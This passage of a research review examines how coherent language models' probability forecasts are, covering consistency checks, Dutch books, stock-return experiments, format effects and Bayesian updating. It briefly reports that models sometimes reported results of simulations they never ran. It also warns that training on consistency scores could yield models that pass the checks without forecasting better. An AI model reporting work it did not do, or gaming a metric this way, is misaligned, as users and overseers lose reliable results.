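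Some checks are also easier than others to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes paraphrase, negation and expected evidence. This forecaster passes seven of the ten checks in total. It passes negation because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, "and-or" because both sides of the equation equal 1, and expected evidence because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Equal answers satisfy paraphrase and "consequence", and 50% is within the permitted range for "and" and "or".

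The same forecaster fails the other three:

- **But:** P(A or B) should be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the answer is 0.5.
- **Conditional:** P(A and B) should be 0.25, but the answer is 0.5.
- **Double conditional:** the probability of all three events should be 0.125, but the answer is 0.5.

On the news questions, these same three checks correlate best with accuracy. That makes sense if forecasters can pass the others by staying close to 50%, which needs no knowledge of the world. The pattern holds only partly on the website questions, where the two conditional checks still correlate best, although the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20.

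Some models compare poorly with a baseline of answering 50% to every question. That baseline scores 0.069 on the conditional check, and GPT-4o mini did only slightly better, averaging 0.062 on the news questions.

### Repairing forecasts by betting them against each other

A correlation can't show whether making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Testing that requires changing the coherence of the forecasts while keeping the model fixed. Paleka and colleagues did this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes related questions, asks the model for a probability on each, and calculates the coherent prices the trader would move them to. It then returns the new price for the original question.

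This doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program answers the first wording by combining 50% with 60%, which gives about 55%, and the second by combining 60% with 70%, which gives about 65%. The two answers are still ten points apart. Repeating the process on its own output brings them closer together, but the number of model calls grows quickly. With all ten checks, one round takes 49 calls and four nested rounds would take 49⁴, which would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o mini and only a few checks.

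The table shows the arbitrage scores on the news questions after four rounds. (For expected evidence, the rounds followed one another with new related questions and were not nested.)

| Check repaired | Score on that check, before and after | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
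| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair worked on the check it targeted, but the other results were mixed. Repairing negation raised the average score on the conditional check from 0.062 to 0.131 and the failure rate on the "and" check from 20% to 65%. It also made the forecasts less accurate.

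A repair that is certain to lower the total penalty over all the questions in a tuple can still make forecasts of the original questions worse, and the Brier scores in the table cover only those original questions. For one round of negation repair under log loss, the new penalty on the original question equals the average of the old penalties on that question and its negation, minus half the arbitrage score. So if the model handles negated questions badly, the repair can make a good answer to the original question worse.

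For example, suppose a model gives 80% to an event and 60% to its negation, and the event happens. The repaired probability is 62%. The log loss on the original question rises from 0.22 to 0.48, even though the total loss over both questions falls. GPT-4o mini's Brier score rose from 0.185 to 0.204 after one round, which suggests that it answered the negated questions much worse than the originals.

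The expected-evidence repair looks much better. The average score improved on all ten checks, and the Brier score fell a little. Paleka and colleagues had hoped for this because each round brings in a related event that might bear on the question, but they don't regard the evidence as clear. Combining several answers may also help just by cancelling out random errors. They suggest comparing the program with a model that considers the same related questions before answering, which would help to explain the improvement.

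They conclude that a model could do well on consistency checks without forecasting any better, and that training on these scores might produce such a model.

### Forecasters in 2026

Later work has kept finding incoherent forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar found them in predictions of stock returns. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on resolved questions improved a small model on most of these checks but made it worse on negation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) build Dutch books from questions about future events, such as whether a film will reach a given critics' rating. They ask a model related questions both in separate chats and in one chat. When they tested how models revise probabilities as evidence comes in, the models generally broke Bayes' rule but did far better when they could reason at length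 and run code.

Accuracy has improved over the same period. Metaculus runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

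ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions taken from prediction markets. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

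In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result, arguing that some of the market questions are easy to answer from sports or climate records and that the systems may be copying market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 ForecastBench forecasters with the prices they had been shown. None clearly beat those prices, and 442 did worse. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat them either, so this doesn't count against parity, but it does make the market questions a weak test of independent forecasting.

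This accuracy implies coherence to some extent. True probabilities are coherent, so if all of a model's answers are within three percentage points of them, the guaranteed profit against those answers is at most 0.03. But these contests score answers to one question at a time, and this limit applies only if the model is just as accurate on negated, combined and conditional questions. Copying market prices would not help with those questions, because few of them have a market price. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that models now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but still occasionally fail to apply probability correctly.

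AI performance is least certain on conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the models of that time did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

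Accuracy on conditional questions is hard to measure because a forecast of what follows a rate cut can't be scored if the bank doesn't cut rates. The institute's researchers plan to address this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. The conditional consistency check works even if the condition never comes true, so testers can already run it on today's forecasters.

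## How the wording and format of a question change coherence

Forecasting websites have published thousands of questions, so a model has probably met many like the ones in the last section. Users also ask questions that resemble little in the training text, and there log loss doesn't directly penalize incoherent answers. A query can be unfamiliar in three ways:

- It may have an unusual subject or time horizon, such as a stock's return on one particular day ten years from now.
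- It may have an unusual format, for example if the model must answer with the number of an option.
- It may come with irrelevant surroundings, such as a remark about the asker's phone battery.

The experiments below show how changing a question affects coherence. None of them measured how different its queries were from the training text, so they provide only indirect evidence about unfamiliar queries.

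### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar ran the largest of these experiments, with 365,100 queries. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each, giving 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and withheld the company's name. They asked for the probability, to four decimal places, of one event on the next trading day.

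The events came from four bins: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. Four bins combine into 16 events, or 14 without the impossible one and the certain one. The researchers asked each question in a fresh session. Because they had built the events, they knew every logical relation between them and could compute the exact guaranteed profit.

The opening stock-return example comes from this experiment. The probabilities were 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two narrow ranges, but 0.8167 for the two together. The bettor's guaranteed profit of 3.3 cents on three tickets is about 0.011 per unit of stake.

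To four decimal places, these numbers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model had probably counted how many of the 60 returns fell in each range. If so, it counted 47 in the two halves combined and 49 in the whole, and the error came from a miscount in at least one session rather than a strange opinion about the stock.

Most of the experiment used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model released ten days before the earliest possible date in the sample. The mean guaranteed profit from betting against it was 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can account for only 0.00005, so the incoherence is real but small. On average, the model's answers were within about a fifth of a percentage point of a coherent set.

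The other 14 models were less coherent, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect those settings. Mistral Small 3.2 came last with a mean of 0.199, nearly a hundred times the figure for GPT-OSS-120B. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91. As with the forecasting checks, the agreement may only mean that better models do better on both measures.

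Coherence can vary much more than accuracy because of the geometry of the Brier score. If the guaranteed profit on 14 questions is g, the guaranteed reduction in average Brier score from becoming coherent is between g²/14 and g². This reduction is between 0.003 and 0.04 for g = 0.2, but at most 0.0004 for g = 0.02, which is hard to detect when outcomes are as noisy as stock returns. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score.

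### Joint events and distant dates

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about less ordinary events. In one version, the prompt showed the histories of two stocks. The model answered 14 questions about each stock and 16 about both, such as how likely stock A was to fall below −1 while stock B landed between 0 and 1. Adding the joint questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the model's average for a single stock.

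Adding questions to a list cannot lower the guaranteed profit, so the researchers also compared lists of equal length. Every list contained the four bins for stock A and four joint questions. In a "linked" list, the joint questions split one of those bins according to what stock B does, so coherence required their probabilities to add up to that bin's. In a "dispersed" list, each joint question belonged to a different bin, and coherence required only that its probability not exceed that bin's. The guaranteed profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked lists. For similar lists about one stock on two days, the difference was 0.0021.

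Small independent errors would produce the same difference even if joint events did not confuse the model, because an inequality can still hold when the answers are slightly off, but a sum must match exactly. The result is consistent with a model that works out each answer from scratch. Showing two histories also made the answers about a single stock less coherent, so the longer prompt itself probably caused some of the incoherence.

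To test longer horizons, the researchers asked about the first trading day after 2, 5 and 10 years had passed. The mean guaranteed profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, between three and four times the next-day figure. The result for ten years was no worse than for two, which suggests that distance in time was not the problem. The rise may instead come from extra instructions in these prompts, such as to assume that the company would still be listed. Small changes of wording also affected other results. GPT-OSS-120B answered next-day questions more coherently when the introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two.

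### Headlines, instructions and a phone battery

In another set of tests, Andrews and Sarkar kept the 14 next-day questions and added text to the prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| The number and share of the 60 returns in each bin | Lower |
| Instructions to count the returns in each bin, start from those shares and then apply judgement | Much higher |
| The company's name | Slightly higher |
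| The company's name and a news headline about it | Much higher |

The first two rows make sense if the model was already counting. Giving a model the counts prevents miscounting, but a model that has to count and then adjust can miscount in any of the 14 sessions and adjust by a different amount in each.

A headline is evidence about the stock, so it should change the answers. A coherent forecaster would change them all together, for instance by moving probability from losses to gains. Here the model had to adjust each of its 14 answers for the news separately. Giving a model more information to improve its forecasts may therefore help each answer but still make the set less coherent.

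The researchers also tried seven short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of them raised the guaranteed profit, and the worst raised it about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and from one in which the asker admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. Mentioning a phone battery at 70% also made the answers less coherent.

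All 14 questions came with the same note, so the sessions did not differ in what the model knew. The gut feeling of 70% suggests how incoherence can arise anyway. Suppose the model moves every answer a twentieth of the way towards 70%. The probabilities of the four bins then add up to

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (4 × 0.7) = 1.09.

A bettor who sells a ticket on each bin is sure to make 0.09 on a stake of 4, or about 0.022 per unit. This is ten times the model's average without a note, even though the shift that causes it would be hard to notice in any single answer.

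If the model had derived all 14 probabilities from one underlying forecast, a note that changed that forecast would have left the answers coherent, even if it made the forecast unjustifiably optimistic. So the notes must have changed the answers separately, or changed 14 forecasts that the model made separately.

### All the questions at once

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, the profit a bettor could guarantee against GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero, about the amount that rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped. But pairing events with a looser relation, such as two ranges that partly overlap, made the answers less coherent than asking one question at a time. A second question seems to help only if the model can use it to check the first.

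Averaging up to five answers to the same question improved coherence only a little, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. The model gives a stable answer to each question, but these answers are inconsistent with one another, which counts against the idea that it has a coherent view obscured by random noise.

Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast between separate and shared chats in their 30 sets of related questions about future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, only 10% of the sets did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one set did for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model. The researchers conclude that the models can apply elementary rules of probability but have no lasting representation that carries over between chats.

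The effect persists in newer models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes a person, such as a keen birdwatcher, and asks models for the probability that an unlikely statement about him is true and the probability that both that statement and a likely one are true. To be coherent, the second probability can't be higher than the first. Asking for both in one prompt instead of separate ones lowered the second relative to the first by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. These averages don't show how often a model broke the rule, and Jhang notes that the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the rule from the effect of answering in one session.

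Coherent answers within a single prompt don't prove that the model already had a coherent view, because it could be choosing later answers to fit earlier ones. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found signs of this with a different task. They gave models two points on a curve and asked for its height at other positions, either one position per prompt or all of them in one. The heights requested together were more consistent with each other, but they were less faithful to the two known points and less often matched the type of curve the prompt specified. Each new height depended on the ones the model had just written, so early errors carried over into later answers.

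Forcing answers to agree can also make them less accurate. In a second experiment, Jhang asked four models, with their reasoning modes off, for the probabilities of three options, exactly one of which was true. The table gives the average distance from the correct probabilities after rescaling each set of answers to add up to 100%.

| How the model answered | Average error, in percentage points |
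|---|---|
| One prompt, with an instruction that the total must be 100% | 8.7 |
| One prompt, without that instruction | 7.4 |
| Three separate prompts | 7.0 |

The last two figures are too close to tell apart, but both are clearly better than the first. For coherent numbers on a short list of options, it may be better to ask for probabilities without constraints and rescale them afterwards.

Each stock prompt included the 60 returns, which are enough to form a coherent view. A model that sees all 14 questions together can count the returns in the four bins once and get the other ten answers by adding. In separate sessions it has to work out the probabilities again each time, and the answers differ slightly. It therefore doesn't seem quite right to say either that the model lacks a coherent view or that it has one and fails to consult it. Questions about a film's ratings or a war come with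 no such data to count. For these questions, the model's probabilities may be coherent within each session but differ between sessions, and a bettor who deals with both sessions can profit from the difference.

Asking related questions together doesn't make every system more coherent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Sending Jev ten related questions in one request changed its answers no more than repeating a request did, and the answers were as incoherent as when the questions were sent separately. Jev's design isn't public, but perhaps it doesn't use its answer to one question when computing the next.

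### Reading the probability in two ways

Li and colleagues also compared the two methods of getting a probability from an ordinary language model, using Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, only one of them correct. For each label, they asked the model whether it was the correct one and, separately, whether it was not. This gave 480 pairs of questions, and the two probabilities of "yes" in each pair should add up to 1.

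| Model and method | Average error in the total | Pairs with "no" more likely both times | Pairs with "yes" more likely both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written numbers | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

The guaranteed profit on a pair is half the error in its total, so it averages 0.15 for Qwen's token probabilities and 0.06 for its written numbers. Both rows use the same questions and network, but their errors tend to go in opposite directions. For the label "entailment", which means that one sentence follows from another, Qwen's token probabilities averaged 11% for the label applying and only 42% for it not applying.

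A single incoherent view inside the model is a poor explanation for these errors, because that view would have to be biased in opposite directions at once. Some of the incoherence comes from the method of reading the probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports a similar effect in small open models answering factual questions. Even when the answer stayed the same, changing the context in which the researchers read the token probability shifted the gap between written and token-based confidence by about the size of the gap itself.

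### The same statement in two formats

Dragonevskiy measured what a bettor could gain by comparing formats. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. Each answered questions about 600 small sets of related statements, some about invented things and some about real capitals, mountains, rivers and people's ages. The sets tested negation, paraphrase, conjunction, chains of comparisons and conditionals, but the main measure left out conditionals. The questions came in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. Dragonevskiy read the probabilities from the first token of the answer.

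Dragonevskiy's project aimed to remove incoherence through training. Before the experiment, Dragonevskiy wrote down a condition for abandoning it. If the median guaranteed profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model, there would be too little incoherence to justify the work. All four medians were below 0.05. Dragonevskiy accepts this as the result of the registered test and labels everything after it, including the comparison between formats, as exploratory.

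| Model | Median profit within a format (registered) | Mean profit across two formats | Statements with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

These profits are per unit staked, so a mean of 0.15 corresponds to an average difference of 30 percentage points between the formats, and a profit above 0.25 corresponds to a difference of more than 50 points. The largest Qwen model did worse than the middle-sized one, so size alone did not eliminate the difference between formats.

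The theorem about two authors predicts gaps of this kind, but these gaps can't be attributed to format alone because the questions also differed in language. The yes-or-no question was in Russian and the true-or-false question was in English. A small model that is worse at Russian than at English would show a gap even if format made no difference.

Measurement errors caused some of the early gaps. In the first run, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted the answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run. Another error came from a template for a model's reasoning mode, which took up the token position meant for the answer. Answers in the numbered format barely correlated with those in the other two formats and flipped when an irrelevant sentence came first, so the table's comparison omits the numbered format.

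A filter meant to catch such faults dropped questions where the expected answers had less than half of the token probability, but it missed all three. Dragonevskiy found them because they produced suspiciously large profits across formats. This is a good reason to compare formats, but it also means that a large profit can come from the tester's mistake rather than the model's.

### Certainty that looks like coherence

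The low medians within a format obscured much greater incoherence on negation in some cases. On negation alone, the smallest Qwen model had a median profit of 0.47 in the Russian yes-or-no format, close to the maximum of 0.5. The 7-billion-parameter model had medians of 0.04 in Russian and 0.11 in English. The registered measure pooled negation with paraphrase, conjunction and chains of comparisons, and a model can pass those other three checks by giving the same confident answer to every question.

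Dragonevskiy later checked how confident the models had been, on a scale where 0 means an answer of 50% and 1 means complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost every question. Even its tenth-percentile score was between 0.70 and 0.94 depending on the type of question, which corresponds to about 95% to 99% confidence. The smallest model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

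A model that answers only 0 or 1 can often contradict itself and still have a median guaranteed profit of zero, which is a perfect score. The guaranteed profit from betting against it on a statement and its negation is 0.5 if the two answers contradict each other and zero otherwise. If the model contradicts itself on 40% of such pairs, the median profit is zero but the mean is 0.2.

The 7-billion-parameter model seems to have behaved somewhat like this. Across negations and paraphrases, the median profit was zero for questions about capitals and about who is older, but 0.43 for which mountain is higher and 0.48 for which river is longer. So the model was coherent on subjects where it probably knew the answers and confidently inconsistent on the others. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent gain in coherence with model size was a gain in unwarranted confidence. SmolLM3 showed a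 healthier pattern because it was much more confident about real things than invented ones, so the problem may come from how Qwen's developers trained that family.

Written probabilities can have the same flaw. In Li and colleagues' study, about 70% of the numbers that Qwen3.8-27B wrote were either 0.05 or 0.95. Its totals were off by more than 0.1 in only 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, but when they were off, the error was usually large.

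To check whether confidence explained Jev's lower average error, Li and colleagues kept only the pairs in which Jev's answer to the first question nearly matched Qwen's token probability. On these pairs, Jev's average error fell to 0.028, while Qwen's was still 0.257. Qwen's token probabilities were about as incoherent when they were near 0 or 1 as when they were closer to 0.5. In many of these pairs, Qwen gave a label a probability near 0 and then also gave a low probability to the statement that the label did not apply.

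## Judgments about logic, conditional probability and hidden causes

When a model's forecasts of real events are inconsistent, a coherence test can't show which is wrong, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Some researchers therefore write questions whose answers follow from information in the prompt, so that they can measure a model's inconsistency and its error separately.

### A pull towards one half

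An early study still used ordinary events, but looked for a pattern in the errors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked separately about A, B and combinations of the two, and put the answers into sums that come to zero for any coherent forecaster. For example:

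- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)
- P(A and B) + P(A but not B) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

Sums that add as many probabilities as they subtract tend to be near zero. Sums with one more addition than subtraction are positive, and those with two more are higher still. Psychologists had found this pattern in people, and all four models showed it too, though the larger models deviated less.

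Zhu and Griffiths explain it with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. A person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and blends the result with a prior expectation that acts like 2β further cases, half of them "yes". If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so an underlying 0% becomes 10% and an underlying 100% becomes 90%. The underlying probabilities are coherent and cancel in each sum, which leaves 0.1 for every added term and −0.1 for every subtracted term. The three sums above are therefore 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

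Testing negation alone would miss this error, because 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1 add up to 1. The forecaster who always answers 50% is the extreme case, with N = 0, which is why they passed the negation check earlier and failed the "but" check.

A rival to the Bayesian Sampler, in which random errors flip some of the imagined cases, predicts the same averages, and the models' answers don't show which theory is right. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they think next-token training makes a model carry out Bayesian inference implicitly. Their derivation assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede may not be true of tokens.

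Later results only partly fit the pattern. Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B on texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. Coherent probabilities for the three labels must therefore average one third, and those for their complements must average two thirds.

| Statement | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 |
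| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 |

For Jev, the top and bottom rows fit a pull towards one half, since the single labels are too high by about as much as the pairs are too low. But the same pull should have lowered the middle row, and it didn't. A pull towards one half can't explain Qwen's token probabilities either, because they are too low for every kind of statement.

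Jev's three single-label probabilities added up to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts, and to 1.14 on average. A bettor who sold it a ticket paying $1 on each label would keep about 14 cents. The sum of its probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064. A small bias affects the negation sum once and the three-label sum three times, so a model can look much more coherent on pairs than on longer lists.

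### Adding up over a hidden cause

Many practical questions depend on something that nobody observes directly, such as which fault a machine has or whether a witness is reliable. If z stands for the possible states of this hidden cause, the law of total probability requires

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z).

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models obey this law, using 1,590 prompts that every model answered. Each question went to a separate session. (The motivation was LawZero's proposed Scientist AI, whose training would penalize inconsistencies of this kind.)

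One item is the question of whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. According to the prompt, claims of this kind are true 30% of the time, and 65% of news sources are careful and get 85% of their reports right, while the rest are careless and get 55% right. The prompt then lists the sources' track records and three new reports. The Vigoum Gazette and one other source report that the plant will not close, and a third reports that it will.

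From these records one can calculate that the Gazette has only a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Suppose a model gives the Gazette the general 65% chance of being careful, without using the Gazette's record, but answers every other question correctly. Its answers about the parts imply a closure probability of 0.65 × 0.114 + 0.35 × 0.374 = 0.205, but its direct answer is 0.307. A bettor could buy bets on the parts from the model for 20.5 cents that together pay $1 on closure, then sell the model a $1 ticket on closure for 30.7 cents.

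Potash measures the gap between the two routes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the gap here is 0.54. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Other items involve a machine with three possible faults, or a claim made of several linked parts. They use invented names so that a model can't answer from memory. Some prompts give every number, while others use only words such as "usually". In those, the model has to supply its own numbers, but its answers should still be consistent with each other.

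### Unstable answers and lasting contradictions

A model might show a gap only because its answers vary with the wording. To check, Potash tested each model on some items in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". Gaps of 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1 on one item average zero, which suggests that the model's answers are unstable but don't show a lasting contradiction. If the gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, they suggest a contradiction that asking again won't remove.

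The average of three gaps still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts it:

(persistent gap)² = average over items of (mean gap)² − (noise variance)/3.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap, with 95% interval | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
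| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large errors can push it above the average gap. That happened with DeepSeek, which was nearly exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

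GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to coherent. Their direct answers differed from their decompositions by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, and by half a point or less on the typical item. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from instability, which averaging several answers would reduce, while much of Gemini's persists. The intervals are wide because they rest on 83 cases. The three wordings are also very similar, so larger changes of wording could produce larger gaps.

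When the prompt stated every number, the fault and news-source items required only calculation, and no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were largest for many-part claims described only in words, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, compared with 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its decompositions, while Gemini's tended to be lower, so these models don't share one human-like bias.

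The test also covers questions about interventions. In a table of 500 batteries, 59.8% of those that technicians charged slowly kept their capacity. But the technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from a newer production line, which last longer anyway. If they had charged every battery slowly, the share would have been

0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 52.6%,

where 0.442 and 0.558 are the shares of batteries from the older and newer lines. The models nearly always gave an answer that matched their own version of this calculation. On one similar item, DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the plain rate among slowly charged batteries, although its answers about the parts correctly implied 60.5%.

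### Gaps as a warning of errors

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). In the earlier forecasting tests, such a link could have arisen because better models do better on both measures. That can't explain a link within a single model, but item difficulty can, since a hard item may cause both a large gap and a large error.

Arithmetic also guarantees part of the link, because if the two routes differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be 0.25 or more from the truth. A large gap is therefore a reliable sign of error even when nobody knows the right answer, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the decomposition was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all items, no model's decomposition beat its direct answer more than half of the time,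 so replacing direct answers with decompositions wouldn't be a good general fix.

Longer reasoning didn't predict coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, but that comparison mixes different developers and effort settings. A better comparison is between the three wordings of one item, which differ in how much reasoning they happen to prompt. Across those wordings, the correlation between reasoning length and gap was between −0.08 and 0.13, and every interval included zero. All seven models did some reasoning, so these results don't show what happens without it.

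### Updating on evidence

Researchers can test a model's conditional probabilities by asking it to suppose something or by giving it the evidence and seeing how its answer changes. By Bayes' rule, evidence should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had only been pretrained, so their results bear directly on what log loss achieves. In one example, they end a conversation about literature with "My favourite author is" and compare the model's probabilities for William Shakespeare and Jane Austen. They then insert a remark about preferring social observers and measure how far the odds move. They calculate how far the odds should move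 using the probability the model assigns to that remark after each author's name.

Across 6,460 such cases, the correlation between expected and actual changes in log-odds rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. Larger models nearly always did better. The correlation also tended to rise with training in the Pythia family, which has checkpoints from different stages of training, but this trend was not significant.

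All the models updated too little on the evidence. The slope for the larger Qwen model was 0.48, so evidence favouring Austen four to one by the model's own likelihoods would only about double her odds. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, so the true shortfall may be smaller. A model that always updated exactly half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation and still break Bayes' rule every time. The rising correlation therefore shows that larger base models respond more appropriately to evidence, but it is a weaker guide to how close they are to coherence.

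Other studies have found deviations that depend on the set-up. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models systematically give less weight to older evidence, which is sensible if the world is changing but otherwise incoherent. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others followed learned rules of thumb that often worked better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation.

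An exact update can give a worse answer than an inexact one because it relies on the model's own likelihoods, which may be wrong. Suppose a model assigns a symptom five times the probability with a disease as without it, when the true ratio is two. An exact update multiplies the odds of disease by 5, but one that moves half as far in log-odds multiplies them by about 2.2, which is nearly right. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the models' picture of the world is wrong. Coherent updating would make such a model's answers worse unless its likelihoods also improved.

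Filbry and colleagues removed this complication by supplying the likelihoods. In a game called ProteinWorld, a model chooses among six experiments to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the exact rules that link classes to results. They found that models update much better with reasoning and code. Without reasoning, models' final probability for the true class was over 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

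In a harder version, the calculation has no exact formula and needs a simulation. Models identified the need for one, but when they couldn't run code, they sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a suitable simulation and did as well as the Bayesian program. Together with Potash's result, this suggests that a model needs enough reasoning or computation to do the calculation, and that more than that adds little.

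### Predictable changes of mind

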